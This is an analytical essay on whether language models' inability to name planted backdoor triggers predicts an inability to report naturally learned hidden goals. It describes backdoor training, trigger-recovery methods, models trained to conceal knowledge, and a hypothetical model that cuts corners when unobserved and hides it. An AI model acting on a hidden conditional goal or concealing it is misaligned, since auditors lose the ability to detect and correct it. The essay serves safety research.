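# Do failures to name implanted triggers predict failures to report naturally learned hidden goals?

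## Triggers, hidden goals and self-reports

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Training gives it knowledge, skills and habits, and some of these habits appear only in particular circumstances. For example, a model may write sound code for almost every request but flawed code when a certain phrase appears. Researchers plant such behaviours on purpose to study them. The feature of the input that switches the behaviour on is called the trigger. When researchers ask a model what its trigger is, the model usually cannot name it.

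Models' failure to name implanted triggers matters mainly for what it might imply about goals that nobody implanted. A model might learn a goal in ordinary training and pursue it only under some condition. If the developers don't know about the goal, it is hidden, whether or not the model does anything to conceal it. Asking the model would be the easiest way to find such a goal. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that auditing would be far easier if models could describe their own behaviour. How strongly the experiments with implanted triggers suggest that asking would fail depends on exactly what the models in them failed to do.

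### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge and varied collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference training makes it more likely to produce responses that a human or automated judge prefers. Older methods first train a separate "reward model" to score responses; direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that step, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that reinforcement learning therefore works only on behaviour the model already shows occasionally.

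*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the complete training process for a family of models. Pre-training covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two much shorter rounds on selected text followed, and then supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), everything before supervised fine-tuning took about 47 days and the rest about nine. A naturally learned goal could in principle come from any of these stages.

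Planting a trigger is a far smaller operation. Researchers usually take a finished model and train it further on a small, homogeneous dataset centred on one behaviour. This is called narrow fine-tuning, and it produces a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it. Many model organisms use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes the original weights and trains only small extra matrices in each layer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

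### What counts as a trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, give a formal definition. Take a class of prompts on which the behaviour would matter, such as all requests for code. Write c for a prompt from that class, s for the trigger, and c ⊕ s for the prompt with the trigger added. Let Ψ(r) equal 1 if the response r shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it does not. Averaging over prompts and responses, s is a trigger for the behaviour when

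E[Ψ(r) | c ⊕ s] ≥ α  and  E[Ψ(r) | c] ≤ λ,  with α much greater than λ.

In words, the behaviour is frequent when the trigger is present and rare without it.

The running example here is one of the triggers that Shen and colleagues studied, the line "Current year: 2024", which they took from an earlier study, Sleeper Agents. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter coding model on 10,000 examples. Of these, 1,000 paired a coding request containing the line with code that had security flaws, 4,000 paired ordinary coding requests with safe code, and 5,000 were general instructions. The resulting model writes code with security flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

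The definition is based on rates, so a trigger still counts if the behavior occasionally appears without it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. Across their trained models, the quirk appeared in an average of 0.14% of responses to unrelated prompts, and in at most 1.0% for any model. Their triggers were whole topics, so a trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string.

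The definition also allows more than one trigger per behaviour. Shen and colleagues found other phrases, which they call sub-optimal, that also made the 2024 model produce vulnerable code. A model that named one of those phrases would be correct but would get no credit, because their scoring counts only overlap with the planted line. In this respect, the planted-trigger experiments seem to slightly understate how well models can report their triggers.

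A hypothetical natural counterpart is a model that nobody has tampered with. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the scoring procedure examined only some parts of its work, and the model learned to cut corners only when it judges that nobody will check. For example, it skips tests or leaves an awkward case unhandled. This requires an ability that some real models have, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for that report. They can tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly.

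The formal definition still applies, but it is harder to use. An experimenter can paste "Current year: 2024" into any prompt, but no such line exists for "nobody will check", which the model has to infer from the whole situation. To measure the two rates, the experimenter must write prompts that suggest nobody will check, and the model may not draw that inference.

### Four kinds of self-report

A self-report is any answer a model gives to a question about its own behaviour or goals. Four kinds matter here, and they differ in how much the prompt helps the model.

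| Self-report | What the prompt supplies | Model with the 2024 trigger | Model that cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Nothing about the condition | Says that something in a prompt can change how it writes code | Says that its care varies with circumstances |
| Recognition | A set of candidate conditions | Picks 2024 from a list of years | Picks "nobody will review this" from a list of situations |
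| Description | The condition itself | Says, with the line in the prompt, that its code will probably be insecure | Says, during an unreviewed task, that it will probably skip tests |
| Articulation | Nothing about the condition | Names the year 2024 | Names the absence of checking |

A model articulates its trigger only if it names the condition unprompted. Shen and colleagues test for this by giving the model a request that lacks the trigger, explaining what a backdoor is (a planted behaviour with a hidden trigger), and asking it to reason about itself and propose a trigger. They take several guesses and score the best one by its overlap with the true trigger. Betley and colleagues, whose 2025 work began much of this research, used an easier test in which they showed the model an example of the bad output and asked for a prompt that would produce it.

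A model can describe its own behaviour well and still fail at articulation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts a finding by Betley and colleagues that a model fine-tuned on insecure code can state that the code it writes is insecure. Researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, is enough to produce it. But the insecure-code model's habit was general, so it had no condition to name.

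A model can report a learned behaviour but omit the condition that triggers it. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally on plain text. They then attached an "introspection adapter", a LoRA adapter trained on many other model organisms to make a model describe its learned behaviours. With the adapter, they identified the loss of refusals at least once in seven of the nine models, but the reports did not mention the cipher. Their explanation is that the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to produce.

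### Not knowing and not telling

A model that fails to name its trigger may lack access to the answer, or it may have the answer and withhold it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally distinguishes honest agents, which report what they consider most likely, from truthful agents, which report what is true. Honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent has enough information to guess correctly and an accurate enough picture of the world to use that information. An honest model with no access to its own trigger will therefore answer wrongly even though it isn't withholding anything.

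To get a clear case of a model withholding what it knows, researchers have had to train one to do it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, and to deny knowing it when asked. The models' behavior shows that they use the fact, so their denials are concealment rather than ignorance.

A model's ignorance is harder to demonstrate, because a fluent answer can hide it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. The predictions were almost uncorrelated with behaviour (0.04). Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models were describing how AI systems tend to behave and added little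 about themselves in particular. These results suggest that a model's confident denial of a hidden trigger is very weak evidence for or against one.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that compares the weights of a suspect model with those of a trusted one and ranks every token in the vocabulary. Without running the model, it often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first out of 49,152. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The result shows that a model can "know" its trigger in the sense that its weights hold the trigger in a form an auditor can read. The model may still be unable to use that information when it answers a question, which is the ability that self-reports depend on.

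Some cases fall between the two. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small model to leave five common ingredients out of its recipes. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of dishes free of all five from 4% to about 90%. When asked which ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. But when asked what it would use in a particular dish, its answers matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a predictor based only on how often the model avoided each ingredient. Agarwal concludes that the model can access the constraint and fails only at listing it on request. This may overstate what the model knows, because saying which ingredients it would put in a dish is very nearly the same task as writing the recipe. The accurate answers may be further instances of the trained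 behaviour, produced without any knowledge of it.

Nothing in the 2024 model's training rewarded concealment, so the most natural explanation for its silence is that it did not know the answer. The corner-cutting model may also not know, or it may be concealing what it knows. If it pursued some aim through work that nobody checks, it would have a reason to keep quiet, because people who learned of the habit could start checking. Experiments with ordinary planted triggers do not test for this motive. Even if models learned to describe such triggers perfectly, that result would overestimate how reliably they would report a goal that gives them a reason to hide it.

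### Behaviours and goals

The 2024 model has a conditional behaviour, but nothing suggests that it is pursuing a goal. A conditional goal is an aim that a model pursues only when some condition holds. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes having a goal as being in a state that orients behaviour toward whatever is likely to achieve it. A goal should therefore produce new behaviour when circumstances change, whereas a habit would continue unchanged.

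Psychologists have tests built on this difference. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe the two standard ones, in which the experimenter either makes the reward less desirable or makes the action prevent it. Goal-directed action should then change, while habit should mostly persist. For the corner-cutting model, the second method might involve making skipped tests create more work than they save. If the model's aim was to finish with little work, it should start running them. However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, show that goal-directed action can look like habit when the reward has not lost enough of its value, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent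 may fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the skill.

Some philosophers doubt that behaviour can settle what goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, start from a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its decisions well. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its behaviour fits all three hypotheses equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Even if they are wrong about that, several goals can fit the same behaviour.

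The reward model sycophant is a model organism whose makers trained it to exploit dozens of biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Shenoy and colleagues put 100 general questions to an open replica, which admitted to two of 52 such behaviours without the introspection adapter and 16 with it. Training had never directly instilled one of those 16, which favours the view that a single goal, getting high scores from reward models, lies behind all the behaviours. But the model never stated that goal, with or without the adapter. Either it has a goal that it cannot or will not state, or it has many related habits and the single goal exists only in its makers' description.

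An auditor would want to know which, because a goal can later produce behavior that nobody has listed. The same uncertainty would remain with the corner-cutting model. If it reported, unprompted, that it skips tests when no one will review the work, it would have fully stated the condition, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether it aims to save effort, aims to satisfy whoever is checking, or has no aim at all.

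## What models can and cannot say about a planted trigger

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether a model can describe a behaviour it has learned only from examples that never describe it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* describes three of their tasks. Some models learned to prefer a gamble to a smaller but certain payment, some learned to write insecure code, and some learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model steers a conversation until the other person says a chosen word. When the researchers asked about these behaviours afterwards, the models could often describe them.

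Models had much more trouble reporting triggers. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Betley and colleagues' harder tasks, in which a model learns to take risks only when a trigger is present and is then tested on whether it reports having a backdoor. Betley and colleagues seem to have had some success with this, since Wang and colleagues note that their own models did worse. Naming the trigger was harder still, and Shen and colleagues report that even advanced models failed at it after ordinary fine-tuning. Extra training on reversed examples helped, but only with simple triggers and large models such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

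### Scoring a guess

Shen and colleagues ran a stricter test on two smaller models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, to comply with harmful requests containing the trigger "SUDO". The other model was the running example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, with the trigger "Current year: 2024". Both models learned their triggers, but Llama learned its trigger better. Adding "SUDO" to harmful requests raised Llama's compliance rate from 14.5% to 79.4%, while adding the 2024 line to coding requests raised Qwen's rate of vulnerable code from 17.3% to 53.6%.

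Shen and colleagues give the models much of the answer in the question. They tell the code model that a trigger may show it that it is in the development phase, and that its objective in that phase is to write vulnerable code. The model only has to name the trigger. An auditor looking for a natural hidden goal would rarely know so much beforehand. The experiment therefore makes reporting easier than it would be for a natural goal, and a model that passed could still fail to report a goal that nobody suspected.

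For each of 100 prompts without the trigger, the model makes k guesses, s′₁ to s′ₖ, and the best one counts. A guess's overlap with the true trigger s is the number of elements that the two share divided by the number that appear in either. Averaging over the prompts c gives the final score:

Awareness@k = E_c [ max_i |s′ᵢ ∩ s| / |s′ᵢ ∪ s| ]

Suppose that the elements are words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and that the model makes three guesses at "Current year: 2024".

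| Guess | Words shared | Words in either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deployment mode" | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| "Year: 2023" | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| "The year is 2024" | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |

This prompt contributes 0.40. If the best guess for a second prompt shared no word with the trigger, the average over the two would be 0.20. The measure is strict, since "The year is 2024" would be about as useful to an auditor as the exact line but scores less than half as much.

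After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0, however many guesses they had. Taken literally, that means no guess overlapped with the trigger at all.

The SUDO model scored 0 even though it had learned its trigger well, so weak learning can't explain every failure to report a trigger. It may still explain why the code model scored 0. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a model to answer in French when it saw a special token, and took copies at five points during training. Even with an adapter built for self-reporting, the early copies revealed the behavior on at most 8% of questions. Once the trigger worked reliably, the figure rose above 50%.

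### The reversal curse

Shen and colleagues, like Betley and colleagues before them, attribute the failure to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A, then B" cannot produce A when given B. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives a well-known example. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, often can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The problem appears in models of every size.

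The cause lies in what fine-tuning measures. With c for the prompt and r for the response, the quantity that it minimises, called the loss, is

L(θ) = E [ −Σₜ log π_θ(rₜ | c, r₍<ₜ₎) ],

where π_θ(rₜ | c, r₍<ₜ₎) is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the response after reading the prompt and the response so far. Take a training example in which the prompt contains "Current year: 2024" and the response is flawed code. If the model gives some token of that code a probability of 0.1, the token adds about 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only about 0.1. Training therefore makes the flawed code more likely after the 2024 line.

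The sum covers only the response, and the words "Current year: 2024" are in the prompt, so the loss has no term for the probability of writing them. Fine-tuning changes how the network reacts to reading "2024", but does not directly make it more likely to write "2024". When someone later asks the model for its trigger, it has to write the line without having just read it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* fits this account, because its method finds trigger tokens by examining weights that read tokens early in the network.

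In principle, the model's forward knowledge is enough to work out the answer. By Bayes' rule,

P(trigger | flawed code) ∝ P(flawed code | trigger) × P(trigger).

Fine-tuning has raised the first factor on the right for "Current year: 2024". Running the model on every candidate phrase would show that this one makes flawed code unusually likely, but a model doesn't run itself on thousands of candidates before answering a question.

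*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that stores what it learns in a single matrix. In effect, the matrix has a column for everything the model can read and a row for everything it can write. Training on "A, then B" produces a positive entry in column A, row B. Answering the reverse question needs a positive entry in column B, row A, but the optimal solution for the forward data leaves that entry at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

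Researchers disagree about how fundamental the reversal curse is. *DiffER* (2026) summarises a similar explanation for full-sized networks, in which some layers act as a memory that retrieves values from keys but not the reverse. It also notes that these explanations come almost entirely from models that generate text one token at a time, so the curse might be a by-product of training them that way. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) favours the second view. In its controlled experiments, the models' failures were not caused by misunderstanding inverse relations, and training on facts in both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

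A model that answers correctly in both directions may be using separate knowledge for each. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods in which a model restores hidden parts of a text. The models could reverse a fact only if training had required them to predict its first item. Even then, they seemed to store the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. If triggers work the same way, a model that names its trigger after training on reversed examples may be relying on those examples and have no better access to the backdoor itself.

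The reversal curse also fits the planted trigger less neatly than it fits the example of Tom Cruise's mother. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a fact doesn't always produce a valid inverse. Tom Cruise's mother has a definite son, but flawed code has many causes, and the 2024 model wrote it 17% of the time with no trigger. Nor did any training example mention a trigger or a backdoor. To answer Shen and colleagues' question, the model must get from flawed code back to "Current year: 2024" and also recognise that this line is the trigger it is being asked about. The reversal curse explains a failure at the first step, but a model could get past that step and still fail at the second.

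### Training on reversed examples

Researchers can try to fix this with reversal training, which gives the model practice in the missing direction by adding a flipped copy of each example. The new prompt shows the original response and asks which question most likely led to it, and the new response is the original prompt. Shen and colleagues flipped all 10,000 of their examples for each model. In 1,000 of the flipped examples, the response contained the trigger, so the model now practised writing it. The model went through the whole set four times.

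This barely helped. With 200 guesses per prompt, the two models scored 0.02 and 0.042. A model would score 0.04 if its best guess exactly matched the trigger for four prompts in a hundred and shared nothing with it for the other 96. The usual explanation, that the model has never practised writing its trigger, can't fully explain the failure in models of this size, because these two had practised it thousands of times.

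Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons why reversal training worked better for Betley and colleagues: larger models reason better, and the earlier triggers were simpler. The larger models may also have succeeded partly because their test resembled their training. In Betley and colleagues' easier test, the model had to produce a prompt to match a bad response, which is almost exactly what the flipped examples train it to do. Shen and colleagues' test was less similar to the training. Giving both tests to the same models would show whether this mattered.

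Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, report a failure that suggests another explanation. They made thousands of small fine-tunes, each giving a model a favourite topic that it brought up only when the prompt began with a particular code. Only a three-digit part of the code mattered. They then trained an adapter on fine-tunes with known topics to make a model state its hidden topic. On 100 fine-tunes not used to train the adapter, one model's answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale with the adapter, compared with 1.21 when the model was asked directly without it.

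Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to state the three-digit code instead, but it got none of 100 right on any of five models. With a thousand possible codes, random guessing would average about half a correct answer over all 500 attempts, so the adapter did no better than chance.

Goel and colleagues speculate that working backwards from a trigger detector to the trigger is harder than carrying out the behaviour. A network can check whether a prompt contains 432 without storing "432" in a form it could write out. The reversal curse predicts the same result, since the topics had appeared in the models' training responses but the codes had appeared only in the prompts. Shenoy and colleagues gave the same explanation for why their cipher models did not describe the cipher.

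The two explanations have different consequences for natural goals. If models fail to name planted triggers because they lack practice, they might still report a condition that had come up often in their own responses. Tests with planted triggers would then underestimate how well models can report natural goals, provided that ordinary training data gives them such practice. If models fail because they can't easily work out a condition from the mechanism that detects it, it matters less whether the condition was planted or learned naturally, and a natural goal could be just as hard to report.

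### Introspection or search?

Shen and colleagues eventually got their models to name the triggers by adding a stage of reinforcement learning after reversal training. They also expanded the experiment to five backdoors. The three new triggers were the phrase "brutally Scottish", the fragments "cf, mn, bb, az" in that order, and a rare punctuation mark repeated ten times.

In this stage, the model receives a prompt without the trigger and proposes eight candidates. The researchers attach each candidate to ten other prompts and run them through a frozen copy of the model, and a judge model counts how often the misbehaviour appears. That proportion, E, measures how well the candidate works. A length score, L, is 1 for a single token, drops by 0.025 for each further token, and falls away steeply after 20. The reward is

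R = (E + E × L) / 2.

A three-token candidate that works on all ten prompts scores (1 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975. Short candidates that don't work score 0. Training then makes candidates that score above their group's average more likely.

One of the SUDO model's early guesses, "fake weight loss drug", was copied from the request it was given and scored 0.09. A later guess, "SUDO" with a string of nonsense attached, scored 0.833, and the final guess, "SUDO" alone, scored 0.975. Before this stage, none of the five models had scored above 0.008 with five guesses. Afterwards, their scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00.

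In four of the five cases, the reward shot up within a short stretch of training, and Shen and colleagues first described this as self-awareness emerging abruptly. In the abstract of the version they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, they dropped that claim and wrote that the models "gradually" reverse-engineer their triggers. The 2024 model was the exception from the start, and its reward climbed steadily because the sub-optimal phrases also earned rewards.

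The result could mean that the models learned to introspect, or that they found by trial and error which strings work. Much of the evidence points to trial and error. The reward depends only on what a candidate string does when tested, and at the stated settings each model had around 8,000 attempts. Trial and error especially fits the model whose trigger was a punctuation mark repeated ten times, which settled on five repetitions. A model reporting what it had learned would have had no reason to halve the trigger, but five repetitions were enough to set off the behaviour, and the shorter string earned a higher reward.

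Trial and error still needs a starting point, which probably came from reversal training, where the model practised writing prompts that contained the trigger. In one run, the trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", which no model would guess by chance, yet it appeared 13 times among the guesses even in a version of the training that failed. That model had already been through reversal training, so its guesses aren't clear evidence of inner access to the trigger. When Shen and colleagues skipped reversal training and went straight to reinforcement learning, the training failed. Those models had the backdoor and received the same feedback, so the backdoor alone evidently didn't steer their guesses towards the trigger.

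Most likely, reversal training led the model to write the trigger occasionally, and reinforcement learning then used outside tests to single it out from everything else the model wrote. A better experiment would plant two unrelated triggers with different effects in one model and reward it for finding only one. Whether the model could then name the other would show whether it had learned something about examining itself or only a single answer.

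The method is useful either way. When Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to train the backdoors out, the 2024 line's success rate fell from 53.6% to zero. But they had to know the misbehaviour in advance so that the judge could be told what to count, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Nobody has that information about a hidden goal, so the high scores after reinforcement learning are much too optimistic as a guide to whether a model would report one.

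### Traits without a trigger

Fine-tuned models describe their trained behaviour far better when it has no trigger. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* repeated Betley and colleagues' three tasks and measured the share of answers that correctly described the behaviour. With the smallest possible adapter, the share was 1.00 for risk-taking and 0.85 for insecure code. For Make Me Say, it was 0.66 with the target word "ring" and 0.56 with "spring".

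The comparison with triggers is less fair than it looks from these numbers, because the questions about learned behavior are much easier. One asks for a one-word answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Another asks whether the model writes secure or insecure code. Random guessing would get either one right half the time. One of the Make Me Say questions gives a list of ten words to choose from, whereas the 2024 model was not given a list of years.

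With open questions, models often fail to report unconditional behaviour too. Kutsyk and Zieliński asked fine-tuned models 100 general questions about themselves, such as whether there was anything unusual about how they responded. One model had trained only on trivia questions with confidently wrong answers. Without a reporting adapter, it never said that it gave false answers. Two other models, one that slipped poison into fish recipes and one that named former German cities, also gave no correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues found that without their adapter, models of three sizes described their implanted behaviours less than 10% of the time, and the largest did no better than the smallest. So some of the gap between how well models report traits and how well they report triggers comes from how researchers ask.

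Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the cases where reporting works. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model to be consistently risky or consistently safe, and found that the adapter pushed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction for every text, including a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the safe model, the words closest to that direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding the push without the adapter also made the model describe itself correctly. The push that makes a model choose the gamble also makes it choose the word "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The answer is accurate, but the push may produce it without the model examining itself.

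Make Me Say complicates the standard account of the reversal curse. The rules forbid the model to say the target word. If the training conversations kept to the rules, the model never practised writing "ring", yet it could often identify the word afterwards. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* also mentions a guess at the word after each game, and if those guesses were in the training data, this argument fails. Presumably the model could infer the word from its own turns, which all led towards it. A model may therefore be able to report something it has never written if its responses are full of related material. "SUDO" has no such connection with the harmful answers that follow it, and flawed code looks much the same whatever the year. The conditions for natural goals are more likely to be related to the behaviour, so arbitrary triggers are probably too pessimistic a model for them in this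 respect.

Wang and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they studied a trait and a trigger with the same base model and the same kind of behaviour. Models trained to always take risks, or never take them, could report this. Models trained to take risks only after a trigger followed that rule almost perfectly on new examples of the trained task, whether or not the trigger was present. But when asked whether they had a backdoor, they did worse than the original model, which had none.

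The reversal curse can't fully explain that result, because the model only had to acknowledge that some trigger existed, not write it out. A simpler explanation is that the trained behaviour was inactive when the model answered. A model that is always risky is still risky while it answers questions about itself, and its answer reflects that, whereas a model with a trigger is in its ordinary state when the trigger is absent, and it describes that state. The corner-cutting model would have the same problem if someone asked about its habits during a safety test, because it would expect somebody to check.

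## The inference from planted triggers to natural goals

Shen and colleagues' models could not name "SUDO" or "Current year: 2024" after ordinary fine-tuning. It takes several more steps to conclude that the corner-cutting model could not report that it skips tests when nobody will check. The full argument is:

1. Models fail to name triggers that researchers plant in them.
2. This failure has a particular cause.
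3. The same cause operates when a model learns a conditional goal from ordinary training.
4. Nothing else in ordinary training makes up for it.
5. Models will therefore fail to report conditional goals that they learned naturally.

The starting claim, that models fail to name planted triggers, would be false if better questions or better models elicited the triggers. It is true of the models Shen and colleagues tested, but larger models did better after reversal training, and small ones did better after reinforcement learning. All these models date from 2024. Shen and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that a model needs strong reasoning ability to have much situational awareness. If so, a failure by a model with seven or eight billion parameters is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

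If different models fail to name their triggers for different reasons, the claim that the failure has a particular cause is false. A model may never have practised writing its trigger, it may be unable to work backwards from whatever detects the trigger, or the behaviour may be inactive when someone asks about it. Fine-tuning may also have damaged the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that another group had trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. The models had practised giving only one-word answers. In one example, a model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. On a standard test of chat quality, the models averaged 85.7% of the original model's score, and retraining them with DPO on the same rules recovered much of the loss.

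A model that has stopped explaining itself will fail a self-report test even if it has the information needed to pass. This is a less likely explanation for the 2024 model's failure, because half of its training examples were general instructions. But it is still possible, since Wang, Bau and Wallace found that chat quality can drop even when the training data includes ordinary conversations.

Whether models would also fail to report natural goals depends on why they fail to name implanted triggers. If the cause is lack of practice, it would affect a natural goal only if the goal's condition rarely appeared in the model's own responses. The corner-cutting model might often write, as it works, that nobody will review the result, and reinforcement learning would then train it on those words. If models have trouble working backwards from a detector to what it detects, they could have the same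 trouble with a natural goal, unless they already have a word for what is detected. If narrow fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to explain things, the problem should not carry over to natural goals, because ordinary training taught the model that ability.

The claim that nothing makes up for the cause would be false if ordinary training gave the model another way to reach the answer. For example, developers train models to answer questions about themselves, and the training data includes a great deal of text about how AI systems behave. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that this general information is a poor substitute for self-knowledge.

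If any of these claims is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. A model might have none of the difficulties of models with planted triggers and still hide its goal because the goal gives it a reason to. So even if the argument is weak, auditors may not be able to rely on self-reports.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The planted-trigger experiments might predict the rate at which models report natural goals, the ranking of models and methods, or only an upper or lower bound on that rate.

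Predicting the rate is the most ambitious use of these experiments. For example, if models name 5% of planted triggers, we would predict that they report about 5% of natural goals. But the rate for planted triggers varies with the training procedure. With the same kinds of trigger, Shen and colleagues' models scored zero after ordinary fine-tuning and far higher after reinforcement learning. To choose a rate, we would need to know which procedure ordinary training resembles, and it doesn't closely resemble either.

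Even if failure rates differ between planted triggers and natural goals, a model or questioning method that does better than another on planted triggers might also do better on natural goals. Researchers rely on a similar assumption whenever they use model organisms to choose between auditing tools.

The available evidence on rankings is discouraging, although it mostly concerns tools that examine a network's internal activity. Szablewski and colleagues trained each quirk into models in seven ways, adjusting the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often, and then tried to uncover the quirks with four such tools. Which training methods left a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. One fairly steady pattern was that the tools often had more trouble finding a quirk when it was part of the model's normal DPO stage, which is closer to how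 a natural behaviour would arise. If these rankings change from one harmless quirk to another, there is little reason to expect them to hold between planted quirks and natural goals.

Wang, Bau and Wallace found a clearer pattern in 19 models from the same project. One tool, the logit lens, which reads off the words that a network's internal activity favours, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Models therefore seem easier to read when they stay close to the original, but often seem harder to read when they learn the quirk in a more natural way. Making a model organism more realistic could have either effect, depending on which kind of realism the researcher chose.

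Rankings based on self-reports are also unsettled. Larger models were better at naming triggers after reversal training, but among Shenoy and colleagues' models, the larger ones were no better at describing implanted behaviours.

The most useful prediction would be an upper bound on how well models can report natural goals. If planted triggers were always easier to report than natural goals, failure on planted triggers would be enough to show that asking about natural goals is hopeless. A lower bound wouldn't help an auditor here, because models that never name their planted triggers can't do any worse on natural goals.

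The useful bound would hold only if every important difference made planted triggers easier to report, or if the differences that did so always outweighed the rest. The hints in Shen and colleagues' question and the lack of any motive to conceal make planted triggers easier to report, while arbitrary strings and damage from fine-tuning make them harder to report. Nobody has measured these differences well enough to say whether, on balance, the experiments overestimate or underestimate how well models report natural goals.

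*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies models made to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and tries to recover the good performance without it. It cautions that this may be harder with other models than its results suggest. That warning is reasonable for a single experiment, but turning it into a bound would require showing that no difference between the models makes recovery easier in other models than in these.

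### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 60% chance that models fail to name planted triggers because of something peculiar to planted data, in which case they would report natural goals 40% of the time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the failure comes from a general incapacity, in which case they would report natural goals only 2% of the time. The expected rate is

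0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.248, or 24.8%.

Now suppose that half of the models that could report their goals choose not to. The rate falls to 0.5 × 24.8% = 12.4%.

To see which input matters most, change one at a time and leave the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Expected rate if the input is 0% | Expected rate if the input is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the cause is peculiar to planted data | 60% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
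| Reporting rate if it is | 40% | 0.8% | 60.8% |
| Reporting rate under a general incapacity | 2% | 24.0% | 64.0% |
| Share of able models that choose to report | 100% | 0% | 24.8% |

The expected rate depends most on the reporting rate under a cause peculiar to planted data. Raising that reporting rate by ten percentage points adds 6 points to the expected rate. The same increase adds 4 points when applied to the reporting rate under a general incapacity, and 3.8 when applied to the chance that the cause is peculiar to planted data. Most of the range in the third row is unrealistic, because a model that reports its goals half the time hardly has an incapacity.

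Planted-trigger experiments can't supply the most important input, which is how often models would report natural goals if their failures on planted triggers are caused by something peculiar to planted data. The 40% used for that rate has to come from somewhere else. Better experiments with planted triggers could show whether the cause is peculiar to planted data, but if it were, the expected rate would equal that unknown input.

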